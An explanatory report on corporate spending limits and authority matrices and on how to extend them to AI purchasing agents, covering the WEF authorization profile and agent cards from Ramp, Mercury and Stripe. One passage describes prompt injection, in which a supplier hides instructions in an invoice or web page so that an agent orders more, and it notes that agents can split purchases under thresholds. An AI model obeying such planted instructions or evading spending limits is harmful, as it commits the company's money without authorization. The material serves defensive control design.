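# Spending limits and approval thresholds for AI agents that buy, pay or commit a company

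## How companies limit who may commit their money

Companies control their spending largely through written rules on how much money each person may commit and who must approve larger amounts. A commitment here means any act that obliges the company to pay or perform, such as an order, a payment, a contract or a renewal. The limits usually rise with job title, so a director may commit more than a manager, and the largest sums need approval from the finance chief, the chief executive or the board.

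These rules were written for human buyers. Companies can now also buy through AI agents, which are software built on a language model that can take actions, such as placing an order, without a person performing each step. An agent that can place orders, make payments or accept contract terms needs a limit too, and the natural starting point is the existing system for employees. A long-standing weakness of that system is that a buyer may be able to get around a limit on each purchase by splitting a large purchase into several small ones.

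### From the board down

In an American corporation, the power to spend starts with the board of directors. The corporate law scholars Fisch, Haan and colleagues (2026) point to section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, which gives the board legal authority over the company. A board that meets a few times a year cannot review every purchase, so it passes part of its power to the chief executive, who passes part of that to others, with a lower ceiling at each step. This formal grant of power to commit the company within stated limits is called delegation of authority.

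Section 13 of the US Securities Exchange Act, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Periodical and Other Reports*, requires companies with publicly registered securities to keep accounting controls that give "reasonable assurances" that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". For example, a rule that managers may buy anything up to $10,000 is a general authorization, while a signature on one contract is a specific one. The statute sets no dollar amounts. It defines reasonable assurance as the degree that would satisfy prudent officials in conducting their own affairs, and it forbids anyone to knowingly circumvent the controls.

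The document at the center of all this is the authority matrix, a table that shows, for each kind of commitment and amount, which role may approve it. Take a fictional company, Aldwick Instruments, which makes laboratory equipment and has a very simple one:

| Role | May approve a purchase of up to |
|---|---|
| Staff | $1,000 |
| Manager | $10,000 |
| Director | $50,000 |
| Finance chief | Any larger amount |

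Real matrices are similar but have more rows and columns. The *Delegation of Fiscal Authority* at Chico State, a California university, lets administrative support staff approve up to $5,000, department chairs $100,000, deans $500,000 and vice presidents $5 million. The president has no limit. Lecturers can fill a shopping cart but can't approve purchases. Each person's limit applies only to the departments and funds the university has assigned to them, so a dean can't approve spending from another college's budget.

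Companies have no standard spending limits and rarely publish their own, but some members of NeuGroup, a network of corporate finance staff, compared theirs anonymously in *Spend Authorization Limits for CFOs and CEOs* (2023). At one company, managers in financial planning approve amounts below $25,000 and directors up to $100,000; the finance chief must approve anything above $1 million, and the chief executive anything from $10 million. At another, with revenue below $5 billion, the finance chief or chief executive can approve up to $25 million without the board's agreement. A third, still led by its founder, limits the finance chief to $2 million.

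### One purchase, from request to payment

Suppose a manager in Aldwick's test laboratory needs three measuring stations at $8,000 each, $24,000 in all. She begins with a requisition, an internal request to buy that binds nobody. Indiana University of Pennsylvania tells its departments that a budget holder's approval of a requisition means the need is real and the money is available, and authorizes the purchasing office to go ahead. Since $24,000 is above the manager's $10,000 limit but within her director's $50,000 limit, the requisition goes to the director, and the finance chief does not see it.

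The purchasing office then sends the supplier a purchase order listing the goods, the prices and the terms. Some organizations check authority again at this point. Under the University of Texas at Austin's *Handbook of Business Procedures*, purchasing staff cannot release an order above their own limit, even verbally, until someone with authority at that level reviews and approves it.

Aldwick becomes committed when the supplier accepts. The University System of New Hampshire's *PO vs. Contract* describes a purchase order as an offer, which becomes binding once the supplier confirms it or ships any part of the goods. The underlying rule is in the Uniform Commercial Code, the body of sales law that US states have adopted. In New York's version, New York State Senate's *Offer and Acceptance in Formation of Contract* (2014), an order for prompt shipment invites the seller to accept either by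 promising to ship or simply by shipping. So the buyer may not hear of the acceptance until a truck is on its way. For practical purposes the last moment at which Aldwick fully controls the outcome is the moment before the order goes out. (Whether an order binds the company when the sender had no authority to place it is a separate legal matter.)

The remaining steps are checking and paying. A university purchasing policy, *Purchase Order* (1987), allows payment once the order, the receiving documents and the supplier's invoice match. This catches an invoice for four stations when only three arrived. It can't prevent an order that nobody should have placed, because by then the company owes the money. At one of the NeuGroup companies, automatic payments need only one treasury approval after the invoice has cleared, and treasury is checking whether there is enough cash on hand.

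Approval has to come before the order, but some purchases skip it or leave no time for it. Indiana University of Pennsylvania calls a purchase "after-the-fact" when a department orders directly from a supplier without a requisition. With a card, the buyer orders and pays at once, so the whole sequence takes a few seconds.

Who must approve a contract can also depend on which amount is compared with the limit. The University of Rochester's *PO and Contract Term* (2022) requires a purchase order to cover a contract's full term, and includes instructions for purchasing staff when a department wants to order one year at a time and renew. At Aldwick, a three-year software contract at $8,000 a year is within a manager's limit if she counts only the first year, but needs a director's approval if she counts the full $24,000 the company will owe.

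### Approval thresholds, hard caps and what they count

People use the word "limit" for several different controls. An approval threshold is the amount above which a transaction needs someone else's approval to go ahead. A hard cap is the amount above which the system refuses the transaction. Either can be a per-transaction limit, which applies to the size of a single purchase or payment, or a cumulative limit, which applies to the total over a period, a task or a group of agents.

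A company can combine these as it likes. Aldwick's $10,000 for managers is a per-transaction limit and also an approval threshold. The other combinations would look like this:

| What the company counts | Above the line, someone else must approve | Above the line, the system refuses |
|---|---|---|
| One purchase | A manager's order over $10,000 goes to a director | A company card declines any charge over $2,000 |
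| A running total | A director must approve once a manager's orders pass $20,000 in 30 days | A software account stops buying once it has spent $5,000 in a month |

The laboratory manager could instead order her three stations separately, at $8,000 each, and approve every order herself. Aldwick would still owe the same supplier $24,000 for the same equipment, but the director would never hear about it. This is threshold splitting, which means breaking one purchase into smaller ones so that each stays below an approval threshold. The US government calls the result a split purchase and forbids employees to make one with its purchase cards.

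A per-transaction hard cap of $10,000 would not have stopped these purchases, because each order is for $8,000. The cumulative threshold in the table sends the third order to the director, because it would raise the manager's total from $16,000 to $24,000. But by then two of the three stations are already on order, and the director would not have learned of the purchase at all if two colleagues had each ordered one station for her.

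The matrix should measure the requirement, meaning the whole need known at the time of buying. If the manager knew on Monday that she needed three stations, the requirement was $24,000, however many orders she wrote. If one station broke in March and another in June, she had separate requirements and did nothing wrong. The orders can look identical in both cases. The difference is what the buyer knew, and no purchasing system records that unless somebody asks for it.

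### What the limits are for, and what they cost

The simplest reason for a limit is to cap the loss from one person's mistake. A staff member at Aldwick who misreads a catalog can waste $1,000 on an order, but not $50,000. Limits also protect the budget. At Illinois State University, the purchasing office cannot see a requisition until a budget officer has certified the funds, according to the university's *Purchase Orders*.

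Auditors emphasize fraud as the reason for these limits. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets control standards for federal agencies, and its *Federal Internal Control Standards* treats authorization as the main way to ensure that only valid transactions go ahead. It pairs authorization with segregation of duties, under which different people should authorize a transaction, record it, review it and handle the goods, so that no one person controls all of it. GAO concedes that two people who collude can still get around this. It also tells managers to consider preventive controls before detective ones, which find problems afterward, because prevention generally uses resources more efficiently.

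Companies also use approval limits to improve judgment, not only to prevent error or dishonesty. The NeuGroup member whose company sends anything above $25,000,000 to the board wanted divisions to consider what was best for the entire company. Aldwick's director may know that another laboratory has two idle measuring stations. If a manager splits the order, the company loses the benefit of that knowledge, even if the supplier is honest and the goods work.

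These steps take time. *Cycle time in days to issue a purchase order*, from the benchmarking organization APQC, reports a median of 2.0 days from requisition to purchase order across 1,250 companies, weekends included. That includes getting quotes from suppliers, so approval alone must usually take less. Illinois State University tells its departments to expect about two weeks once the purchasing office has the request. In the NeuGroup exchange, the finance chief's colleague at the founder-led company warned that low limits risk "a bottleneck at the top". An employee who has waited two weeks for a $12,000 order has a reason to split the next one into two orders of $6,000, even with no intent to defraud.

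### How many companies have a matrix

The best figures come from a fall 2024 survey by the accounting firm EY and the Society for Corporate Governance. Its respondents included chief legal officers, general counsels and corporate secretaries, and nearly 90% of their companies had a delegation of authority policy (*Ernst & Young LLP and the Society for Corporate Governance release*, 2025). *Delegation of Authority Practices & Guidance* (Morrison, 2025) reports that, of 207 respondents, 79% had a formal or written policy with approval thresholds and another 11% had an informal one.

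A policy does not necessarily include a matrix, though. Of the 176 respondents who described their policy's format, 54% had a memo together with a matrix. That is just under half of all companies surveyed, but the share with a matrix is probably higher, since some of the others may use one without a memo. The share may well be lower among companies in general, because members of a society for corporate governance are not a random sample of businesses.

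It is harder to establish whether the policies work. APQC asked 311 finance professionals, in a survey that its *Delegation of Authority Policy* (2025) dates to 2024. Kelley Pruetz, APQC's principal research lead, reports that 71% called their company's policy effective. That figure is not a success rate, because finance staff often administer the rules they were rating and nobody counted unauthorized purchases.

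In the APQC survey, 45% of respondents complained of problems with trust and control, and 41% of inconsistent follow-up. EY's *How delegation of authority (DOA) can enhance operational efficiency* reports that respondents had difficulty tracking and enforcing their policies. It also reports that only 40% of companies regularly trained people on policy changes (Morrison gives about 35%) and that 49% had no formal policy on materiality, meaning how large an amount must be to matter to the company. Software seems to help somewhat. According to APQC's *Delegation of Authority*, 75% of organizations that ran their purchasing and accounts on an integrated planning system rated their policy effective, compared with 64% of those without one. However, better-run companies may simply be more likely to have such systems.

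### When the buyer is an AI agent

A matrix like Aldwick's works partly because people are slow. An employee who placed hundreds of orders in a day would have no time for anything else, and somebody in purchasing would notice. An AI agent with the staff limit of $1,000, placing one order a minute for eight hours, can commit $480,000 in orders that all comply with the matrix and never reach a manager. Aldwick can run twenty copies of the agent about as easily as one, which brings the day's total to $9.6 million. Sending all these orders to a person would create a backlog, because the approvers are no faster than before.

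Employees also risk punishment if they evade a limit. GAO observes that controls can deter fraud by making detection and prosecution more likely, and an employee who splits an order to stay under a limit knows that an auditor may find it and that she may lose her job. An agent has no salary or career, so the prospect of dismissal will not deter it, though its training may lead it to respect a limit. Copies of an agent also make poor checks on each other. Segregation of duties relies on people with different interests and blind spots, and when one copy of a model approves what another requested, both may make the same mistake.

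Outsiders can also tamper with an agent's instructions. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and does not reliably tell them apart. A supplier can hide an instruction in a web page or an invoice to order ten units instead of one, and an agent that reads it may obey. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Con artists usually have to deceive human buyers one at a time, but the same hidden instruction can work on every copy of an agent that reads it.

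Where a company puts the limit therefore matters as much as the amount. If Aldwick writes "never spend more than $1,000" into the agent's instructions, anyone who can tamper with the instructions can remove the limit. If the purchasing system instead refuses orders above $1,000, the limit holds even when the agent is confused. GAO's standards already allow managers to grant authority by attaching it to a person's credentials in an information system, and describe automated controls as generally more reliable than manual ones. Both ideas apply to software with little change.

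An agent is harder to fit into the rows of the matrix. Morrison found that most companies set a person's threshold by rank, and an agent has no rank. Someone at Aldwick therefore has to decide how much the agent may commit, for which purchases, and which employee is responsible for the result.

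## Adding AI agents to the authority matrix: the World Economic Forum's authorization profile

An authority matrix can cover managers in one line, as Aldwick's does, because each manager also has a job description, a boss and some sense of what not to sign. An AI agent has none of these unless somebody specifies them, so its row has to be longer.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consulting firm Capgemini, offers a form for this, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. The form covers all kinds of agents, so a company has to adapt it to control purchases.

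### Capability and authority

Capability is what a system is able to do, and authority is what it has a right to do. An Aldwick intern who finds the finance chief's password on a sticky note has the capability to send $2 million abroad, but not the authority.

Bucci and Lu examine the distinction between capability and authority in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, written for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which works on technical standards for digital identity. They argue that rules, professional norms and personal accountability keep the two separate among people. In automated systems, they say, only explicit controls can do this, and a system without them will do whatever it is able to do. The report is an early draft whose abstract is still a placeholder, and it sets out principles rather than a form to fill in.

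In purchasing, the danger is giving one agent access to too many systems. *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), from the trade publication PYMNTS, warns that a company can "collapse decades of financial controls into one identity" by giving an AI access to email, purchasing, accounting and payment systems. Such an agent could request a purchase, order it, confirm its arrival and pay for it, a combination of tasks that Aldwick would never give one employee.

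### The profile's seven sections

Each profile covers one agent, or one team of agents, doing one job. If Aldwick used the same software to order laboratory supplies and to book travel, it would write two profiles. These could give the software different amounts of freedom, depending on the workflow, the risk and what the company is comfortable with, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* (2026).

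The person in the business who answers for the agent's results is the deployment owner, and she fills in much of the form:

| Section | What it records | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's job, its boundaries and its named owner | Deployment owner |
| B. Operating context | The workflow, users, systems, data and jurisdictions | Deployment owner, with IT and data staff |
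| C. Authority and consequential events | Which actions the agent may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take | Deployment owner, with risk and compliance staff |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical control behind each limit | Engineers |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Tests the agent must pass before release, and before any increase in its authority | Deployment owner, with developers and subject experts |
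| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What the agent did, what went wrong and what changed | Operations staff |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization | Approvals, review dates and the events that force an early review | Governance and risk staff |

Sections C and D connect company policy to system settings. In section C, the owner lists every action with serious legal, financial or other effects. For each, she records why it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, who must approve it and where to escalate problems. In section D, the engineers must name a technical control for every limit in section C. If Aldwick writes in section C that orders above $500 need the laboratory manager's approval, the engineers must identify in section D the purchasing system setting that holds those orders.

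The company can't start building until the deployment owner and a separate risk owner have approved this draft. Before the agent goes live, the engineers must show that the controls work in the real system and that nobody can bypass them in normal operation. They also test whether staff can pause the agent and revoke its access.

After release, the company reviews the profile on a schedule it sets. It must also review it earlier if the agent's job, tools or authority change, if an incident occurs or if the agent's behavior drifts.

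The World Economic Forum also has a rule that when one agent calls on another, the second may do only what both agents' profiles allow. If an agent with a $500 limit calls on one with a $1,000 limit, the second can spend no more than $500 on the first one's behalf. This prevents an agent from using another agent's larger limit, but it doesn't by itself prevent the first agent from calling on ten others to spend $500 each.

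The profile is weakest on money. The playbook suggests spend caps and cost-per-task thresholds, but these mainly address the cost of running the agent, such as repeated calls to a language model. It lists "financial actions" among the permissions to define and leaves the company to decide how to measure the size of a purchase.

### A form for financial firms

The FSI Agent Governance Framework (2025) is an openly published set of documents for financial firms that use Microsoft's AI agents. Its template for an Agent Action Authorization Matrix covers many of the same topics as the profile, but is closer to something a purchasing department could use. It has blanks for a business owner, a technical owner and an approver from compliance or risk, and it requires an enforcement mechanism and an alert for each prohibited action. It also has a blank for a daily dollar limit, alongside limits on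 actions per minute and working hours.

One sample entry prohibits the agent from executing any financial transaction. The firm enforces this by never giving the agent the software connection it would need. The agent can still draft an order for an employee to place, which is safer than letting it buy but saves less time.

The *Template* lists the dollar limit among those that nobody can override, but suggests enforcing it with an approval step, which would make it an approval threshold rather than a hard cap. The tests before release include attempts to use a prohibited connection, perform a prohibited action and exceed the rate limit, but no attempt to exceed the dollar limit. A company adapting the form for purchasing should add that test, and another in which two orders, each acceptable alone, together exceed the daily spending limit.

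### Whose limit the agent gets

Aldwick could let the agent use the laboratory manager's limit. This would take no new paperwork, and orders above $10,000 would still go to the director. But if the agent also works through her account, it can do everything else she can, such as approving her staff's requests. The purchasing records also won't show which orders she placed herself.

The alternative is to delegate only part of the manager's authority, which Bucci and Lu call attenuation. They recommend granting the minimum the task needs. An agent that orders filters and pump parts may never need more than a few hundred dollars at a time, so a $10,000 limit would add risk but little convenience.

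An agent should also have its own login. The *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide to granting authority to AI agents in security teams, recommends a separate identity for each workflow. If one identity combined all of an agent's permissions, the most generous would apply everywhere. The guide treats spending as its own class of action, apart from reading, writing, sending and deleting, because an agent can use up a budget before anyone looks. In one sample row, an agent that sorts reports of software flaws may label them and close duplicates on its own, but it may only recommend the size of a reward. A person decides the amount and pays it.

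### Who answers for it

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) describes One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents in early 2026. The company deploys no agent without a named business owner who is accountable for the results. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciled financial records, and a finance leader on the AI team looked after it day to day. The account relies partly on material that One NZ approved and doesn't report how often the agents made mistakes.

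A single owner has a conflict of interest, because she benefits from the agent's work and may want too high a limit. This is a good reason for the separate risk owner in the World Economic Forum's profile, who must approve the first grant of authority and any increase. Small companies may not have enough people for a separate risk owner. The financial framework's *RACI Matrix* lets one employee hold several roles but calls for separate duties for critical controls. At Aldwick, the laboratory manager could own the agent while someone in finance approves changes to its limit.

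### When the grant expires and when it grows

An employee's authority ends when she leaves or changes jobs, but an agent doesn't leave, so its authority can outlast the reason for it. The financial *Template* recommends a review every quarter for its most closely supervised agents. The *Security Autonomy Matrix* gives every row an expiry date. If nobody renews the row, the agent can keep working, but a person has to approve each action it used to take alone. An expiry date is a better default because missing a review changes nothing, while letting a row expire inconveniences the person who is supposed to renew it.

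The guide argues that a new model should also prompt a review of the agent's authority, because the agent earned that authority under the old one. Holmström (2026) likewise recommends periodically renegotiating delegated authority as models, tools and work practices change. The Responsible AI Institute's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* blames failures of transaction agents on the lack of any formal trigger for review, which meant that nobody had to revisit the original approval as the systems grew. The institute promotes a classification tool with such a trigger, so it has an interest in that diagnosis.

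All of these frameworks favor starting with low limits and raising them with experience. One NZ introduces agents to small groups of customers first. Letting agents earn more freedom also has a practical benefit, because rules that only restrict tend to push staff toward unapproved tools, according to the FSI Agent Governance Framework's *Governance Fundamentals* (2026). In the *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a clean quarter may justify more freedom and a listed failure may remove it, but only the accountable person can grant an increase.

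A clean record is limited evidence for raising an agent's spending limit, however. Suppose Aldwick's agent places 300 orders without a mistake. An agent with a 1% error rate would still have about a 5% chance of such a run if its errors were independent (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so the record can't rule out that rate. If all 300 orders were below $500 and Aldwick raises the limit to $5,000, the largest possible loss from each mistake rises tenfold, but the evidence comes only from small orders. The record is also a poor guide to the risk of attack, because attackers have more reason to target an agent that can spend more.

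### Price and total contract value

All of this assumes that the company compares the right number with the limit. A monthly price understates the cost of a three-year contract even more than the first year's price does. Software at $200 a month is within Aldwick's staff limit, but it costs $7,200 over three years, or $14,400 if nobody cancels in time and the contract automatically renews for another three. The contract may also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover the other party's losses, which could cost more than all the payments together.

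The better measure is total contract value, which is everything the company would pay over the life of the contract. Public buyers have detailed rules for calculating it. *Supply contracts*, a British guide to public purchasing, values a one-year contract with options to extend as if every extension were used, even if the buyer is unsure about extending. It counts a contract with no fixed term as 48 months, so an open-ended subscription at $200 a month would be valued at $9,600. In European Union tender notices, the estimated value covers the "whole duration, including options and renewals", according to the definition quoted in *Estimated value BT-27 and BT-58, BT-53 and BT-94 fields*.

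These rules can overstate what the buyer owes. Aldwick can decline an option, and it can leave a month-to-month subscription by paying for one more month. Overestimating still makes sense for an agent, because it usually leads only to an unnecessary approval. A company that gets too many unnecessary approvals could count cancellable subscriptions as twelve months. It should not be as lenient with automatic renewals, which bind the company unless somebody remembers to stop them.

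The cost of an indemnity can't be calculated by multiplication, so the matrix needs a second test for contract terms. GitLab, a software company, checks both value and terms. A GitLab staff request, *Automation contract approval procedure*, describes an approval chain that includes the chief executive for contracts above 50k. GitLab's *Procurement Guide* requires a stamp from the legal team on every contract, whatever its value, and allows only authorized people to sign.

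### Aldwick's agent buys three things

Aldwick's row for a laboratory supplies agent might look like this. The amounts are only illustrations.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job | Order parts, consumables and software for the test laboratory |
| May order alone | Total contract value up to $500, from an approved supplier, on terms the company's lawyer has already read |
| Needs approval | The laboratory manager approves anything above $500 and up to $10,000, and any order that takes the agent's total above $3,000 in 30 days. The lawyer reads unfamiliar terms. |
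| System refuses | Total contract value above $10,000, or any contract with an automatic renewal or an indemnity |
| Who answers for it | The laboratory manager. The finance chief must approve any increase. |
| Expiry | Six months. After that the manager approves every order until she and the finance chief renew the grant. |
| What reopens it | A wrong order, a new model, or access to a new system |

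The agent first orders a $340 seal kit for a vacuum pump. The supplier is on the approved list, the lawyer has read its standard terms, and the agent has spent $900 in the past 30 days. The purchasing system sends the order, and the manager can find it later in the log.

Next, the agent tries to buy calibration software at $200 a month for three years, with no renewal. The system multiplies the monthly price by 36 and holds the order. The lawyer reads the contract, and the manager receives a request that gives the cost as $7,200. She can approve it herself because it is below her $10,000 limit.

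The third purchase is a data storage service at $28 a month for one year, or $336 in total, slightly less than the seal kit. But the contract requires Aldwick to cover the supplier's losses if anyone sues over the data, so the system blocks the order. The manager can't release it with a click. If she still wants the service, she has to take it to the lawyer as her own purchase.

The last result depends on how the system detects the indemnity. If it relies on the agent's summary of the contract, a careless reading or a hidden instruction in the document could cause the agent to leave out the clause. The World Economic Forum warns against relying solely on AI to check any critical limit. Aldwick therefore compares the contract with a list of terms that the lawyer has already read, and sends her any term that isn't on it. Bucci and Lu give the general rule that a system should deny an action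 unless it can establish that the action is authorized.

Total contract value includes all 36 payments in a contract, so it also prevents a large commitment from being approved as a series of small ones. But it doesn't combine separate contracts, so the manager could still split her $24,000 order for measuring stations by asking the agent for them one at a time. Under both the $500 threshold and the agent's 30-day total, each order would go to her, not to the director. To prevent this, Aldwick would have to add up her approvals as well and send the larger total to the director.

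### Whether the document enforces anything

A spending limit written in a table may not be enforced. The table can list a $500 limit for an agent whose login allows it to spend $50,000. Bucci and Lu distinguish between deciding whether an action satisfies a policy and blocking it when it doesn't. They call it a common failure to assume that a system with policy rules will always enforce them.

The technology may not be ready either. According to the *Security Autonomy Matrix*, few of the products that agents connect to can require approval for one class of action while allowing another without it.

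The better forms make enforcement a condition of approval. Under the World Economic Forum's profile, if a limit has no technical control behind it, section D is incomplete and the agent can't be released. The *Template* requires staff to attempt forbidden actions and confirm that the system blocks them. If neither the software nor a manual check can enforce a limit, the *Security Autonomy Matrix* tells the company to reduce the agent's authority to a level the company can enforce. Someone also has to choose the limit before any payment card or purchasing system can apply it.

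I think this reply refutes the claim that the documents are useless, but it shows only what they require, and a company can sign a form without running the tests.

Neither the playbook nor the financial template includes results from companies that have used it. The most useful evidence would come from regularly comparing the written limits with the live settings, as the *Security Autonomy Matrix* recommends. Aldwick could do this in a few minutes by having the agent attempt a $501 order.

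Even perfect enforcement covers only what the company has expressed as a rule. Bucci and Lu point out that a credential may record which actions a system can take without recording the purpose or conditions behind the permission. The system can then comply with its authorization and still depart from what the person who granted it intended. Under Aldwick's row, for example, an agent can place two $400 orders for one $800 need without either order reaching the manager who wanted to see anything above $500.

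## Corporate cards for AI agents: Ramp, Mercury and Stripe

The easiest way to let Aldwick's agent buy a seal kit is to give it a card number, since most online shops take cards. The card issuer enforces the spending limit, so it holds even if the agent follows a hidden instruction.

Several financial companies now offer cards for AI agents, and three have published detailed documentation. Ramp sells corporate cards and expense software, Mercury offers business bank accounts, and Stripe is a payments company whose customers can set up their own card programs. Their documents describe how the products should work and are not independent tests.

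### From checkout to settlement

When the agent enters a card number to buy the $340 kit, no money moves yet. The supplier's bank first sends a request through the card network to the institution that issued the card, called the issuer. Increase, which provides banking services to software developers, calls this request an authorization.

For a card issued through Stripe, Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* gives the steps in this order:

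1. Stripe checks that the account has enough money, that the card is active and that the charge is within the company's limits and other restrictions. If not, Stripe declines the charge.
2. If the company has written software to decide on charges, Stripe sends it the details and waits for an answer. If the company has no such software, Stripe approves the charge.
3. Stripe returns the answer through the card network to the shop.
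4. If the answer was yes, Stripe sets aside $340 of the company's money.
5. The supplier collects the money. This is settlement, and it fixes the final amount.

Charges normally settle within 24 hours, though those from hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days, according to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*. A company's spending limits apply only before Stripe approves a charge. After that, the supplier can collect the money even if the company switches off the card.

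The company's software has 2 seconds by default to approve or decline a charge. A program can look up an order in that time, but a manager has no time to read it, so card limits are mostly hard caps. A company that wants an approval threshold must get the approval before the agent reaches the checkout, or decline the charge and let the agent try again later. Stripe's consumer wallet, described in *Giving agents the ability to pay*, takes the first approach. A person reviews each request before the agent receives any card details.

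### What a card can restrict

The authorization request contains the amount, the merchant's name and location, and a four-digit code for the merchant's line of business. Stripe's example contains no list of items and no contract terms. If the agent signs up for calibration software at $200 a month for three years, the issuer receives a request for $200. A card limit therefore can't account for the contract's total value, so the company has to calculate it before the agent pays. Declining the later charges wouldn't cancel the contract.

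Merchant codes let a company limit a card to certain kinds of business. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* gives the example of an AI travel agent whose card works only with airlines and hotels. Ramp's *Limits & restrictions* lists thirteen categories in which agents can't buy, including betting, securities dealers, pharmacies and dating services.

Category restrictions help prevent absurd purchases, but a category describes the shop, not what the agent buys there. A card that works at electronics suppliers can pay for a measuring station or a games console. Restricting the card to one named merchant is tighter but still doesn't control which items the agent buys.

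### Ramp: a new number for each purchase

Ramp's *Agent Cards* describes a design in which the agent requests a new card number when it is ready to buy and never holds a permanent card. Ramp ties each number to one merchant and caps it at the requested amount. The number expires after the first authorization or after 12 hours, whichever comes first.

The cap depends on figures the agent supplies. Ramp's *Agent Card Checkout*, a set of instructions for agents, requires the agent to provide the merchant's name, website and country, the amount, the currency and the fund that will pay. An agent that mistakenly asks for $900 instead of $90 gets a number capped at $900, if the fund allows it. The single-use number mainly protects the company from other people, since a shop can't charge it again and a thief who steals it after the purchase can't use it.

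The agent's spending is limited by a fund, the budget from which Ramp cards draw. Each fund has a dollar limit that Ramp renews at a frequency the company chooses. An administrator can also set a maximum for each transaction, according to Ramp's *How is a per-transaction spend limit set on an individual card?* Ramp sets a default ceiling on agent cards for the whole business, and a company that needs more has to ask Ramp's support staff.

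Ramp's instructions also tell the agent to go ahead with a purchase only if a person has already approved the exact merchant, purpose, total, currency and fund. If the shop declines the card, the agent may not switch to a fund the person hasn't approved. These rules are sensible, but an agent can ignore any limit written into a prompt, and then only the fund limit would still restrict its spending.

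A card number that expires after one authorization also can't pay for a subscription, and Ramp doesn't yet support charges to a stored card. This is partly an advantage for Aldwick, whose agent isn't allowed to buy anything that renews automatically. A company that wants an agent to manage software subscriptions will need a different card.

### Mercury: a lasting card with a limit that people set

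Mercury's *Agent cards* describes a more conventional card. A person creates it in Mercury's web or mobile app, marks it as an agent card and sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit. The agent can then retrieve the card number, expiry date and security code through Mercury's software interface and use them at any online merchant that accepts Mastercard. Only a person can change the limit or unfreeze the card.

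This suits recurring costs such as advertising and software, but the limit covers a period and not a purchase. If Aldwick sets $1,000 a month, the agent can spend all $1,000 on the first morning in one charge. A daily limit of $100 would slow it down, although the agent could then spend about $3,000 over the month. (The choice of period has other effects, which matter more when several agents are spending.)

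Mercury warns that once an agent has retrieved a card's details, their safety depends on the agent and on the AI company whose platform it uses. If the card number stays valid after the first purchase, anyone who copies the details from a log can keep charging the card up to its limit until someone freezes it.

Companies can reduce this risk by limiting where the card works, so that a thief who steals a card restricted to one advertising company, for example, can't easily use it to buy laptops. Mercury's launch announcement, *Mercury Launches Spend with Agent Cards and Intelligent Budgets* (carried by 01net.it), describes budgets that can restrict merchants by name or category and decline charges that would exceed them.

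### Stripe: limits and the company's own code

Stripe gives the company more choices but also more work. The company can limit spending per charge and over a period, restrict it by category and country, and issue single-use or reusable cards. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* also lists restrictions on individual merchants, which are available only to customers admitted to a private trial.

Stripe's guide for agents uses sample limits of $100 per charge and $1,000 a month. Suppose Aldwick adopts them and its agent needs $600 of vacuum fittings. A single $600 charge would fail, but six $100 orders would go through. That would leave $400 for the month, so the agent could make four more $100 charges before the monthly limit blocked the next one. Only the monthly limit caps total spending, because the agent can stay within the per-charge limit by splitting a purchase into more charges.

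Even that bound is approximate, because Stripe's periods start at midnight UTC and do not always cover the most recent 30 days, and its running totals can lag by up to 30 seconds. If twenty copies of the agent each charged $100 to the same card within those 30 seconds, they might spend $2,000 against a limit of $1,000.

The company's own code can do better than a fixed limit. In Stripe's example, a request to pay Acme Supplies $99 includes labels that the company attached when it issued the card: the agent's identifier, the order number and the allowed merchant. Aldwick could issue a separate card for each approved order, with the order number as a label, and have its code add up the charges. If the manager approved $100 for an order and the agent tried to charge $100 six times, the code would decline every charge after the first.

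This works only if the agent can't create the orders itself. An agent that can open six orders for one need will get six cards, and every charge will match its label.

Aldwick must also decide what happens when its code is down. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* explains that if Stripe receives no answer within 2 seconds, it approves or declines according to a setting the company chose. Approving lets purchases continue during an outage but skips every check that exists only in the company's code. Declining seems the better default for an agent that can try again at any hour.

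The three designs compare as follows:

| | Ramp | Mercury | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | A new number for each purchase | A lasting card | Either kind |
| Limit on one charge | The amount the agent requests, within any maximum on the fund | Only what remains of the period's limit | A limit the company sets, or its own code |
| Limit on the total | The fund's limit | A daily, weekly or monthly limit on each card | Limits on each card and on each cardholder |
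| Limit on the supplier | The merchant the agent names, plus any restrictions on the fund | Merchant name or category, through a budget | Category, country or the company's own code |
| How $600 could get through | Six numbers for $100 each, if the fund has $600 | One charge, if the period's limit allows it | Six charges of $100 under the sample settings |

### Charges that settle above the limit

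The company may pay a different amount from the one the issuer approves. In one of Stripe's examples, Stripe authorizes $75 and the merchant settles for $92. An $80 card limit would not have prevented the $92 payment, because the limit doesn't apply at settlement.

Some charges above the authorized amount are legitimate, such as when a restaurant adds a tip or the final shipping cost is higher than expected. Airwallex's *Handle Overcaptures*, from another card issuer, reports that card network rules allow most online merchants to collect up to 15% more than the authorized amount, and restaurants and taxis up to 20%. The issuer has to honor these charges. Visa says its 15% allowance covers taxes and shipping.

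Under the 15% rule, the merchant in Stripe's example could have settled for up to $86.25, so the last $5.75 would be outside the allowance. Stripe suggests that an agent could compare the two amounts automatically and dispute the full $17 difference. The company must file the dispute within 110 days, after the money has left its account, and the merchant may have a good defense for most of the difference.

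A company can allow for this when it sets the limit. If Aldwick wants no online purchase to cost more than $500 after a 15% increase, it should set the card's limit at $434, because $434 × 1.15 is $499.10. Similarly, charges authorized up to a monthly limit of $1,000 could settle for $1,150.

Single-use cards have a rarer version of the same problem, because a merchant can sometimes force a charge through without asking for authorization. Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* gives the example of a single-use card that Stripe cancels after a $15 purchase. The merchant then forces a further $5 charge, and network rules require Stripe to pay it. The company's remedy is again to dispute the charge afterward.

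Hotels often request a second authorization when they want to charge more. If a hotel has a $100 hold and wants another $20 for room service, Stripe sends a new request, and the company's code can decline the extra $20. The problem arises only when the merchant changes the amount at settlement without requesting another authorization.

### Who can raise the limit

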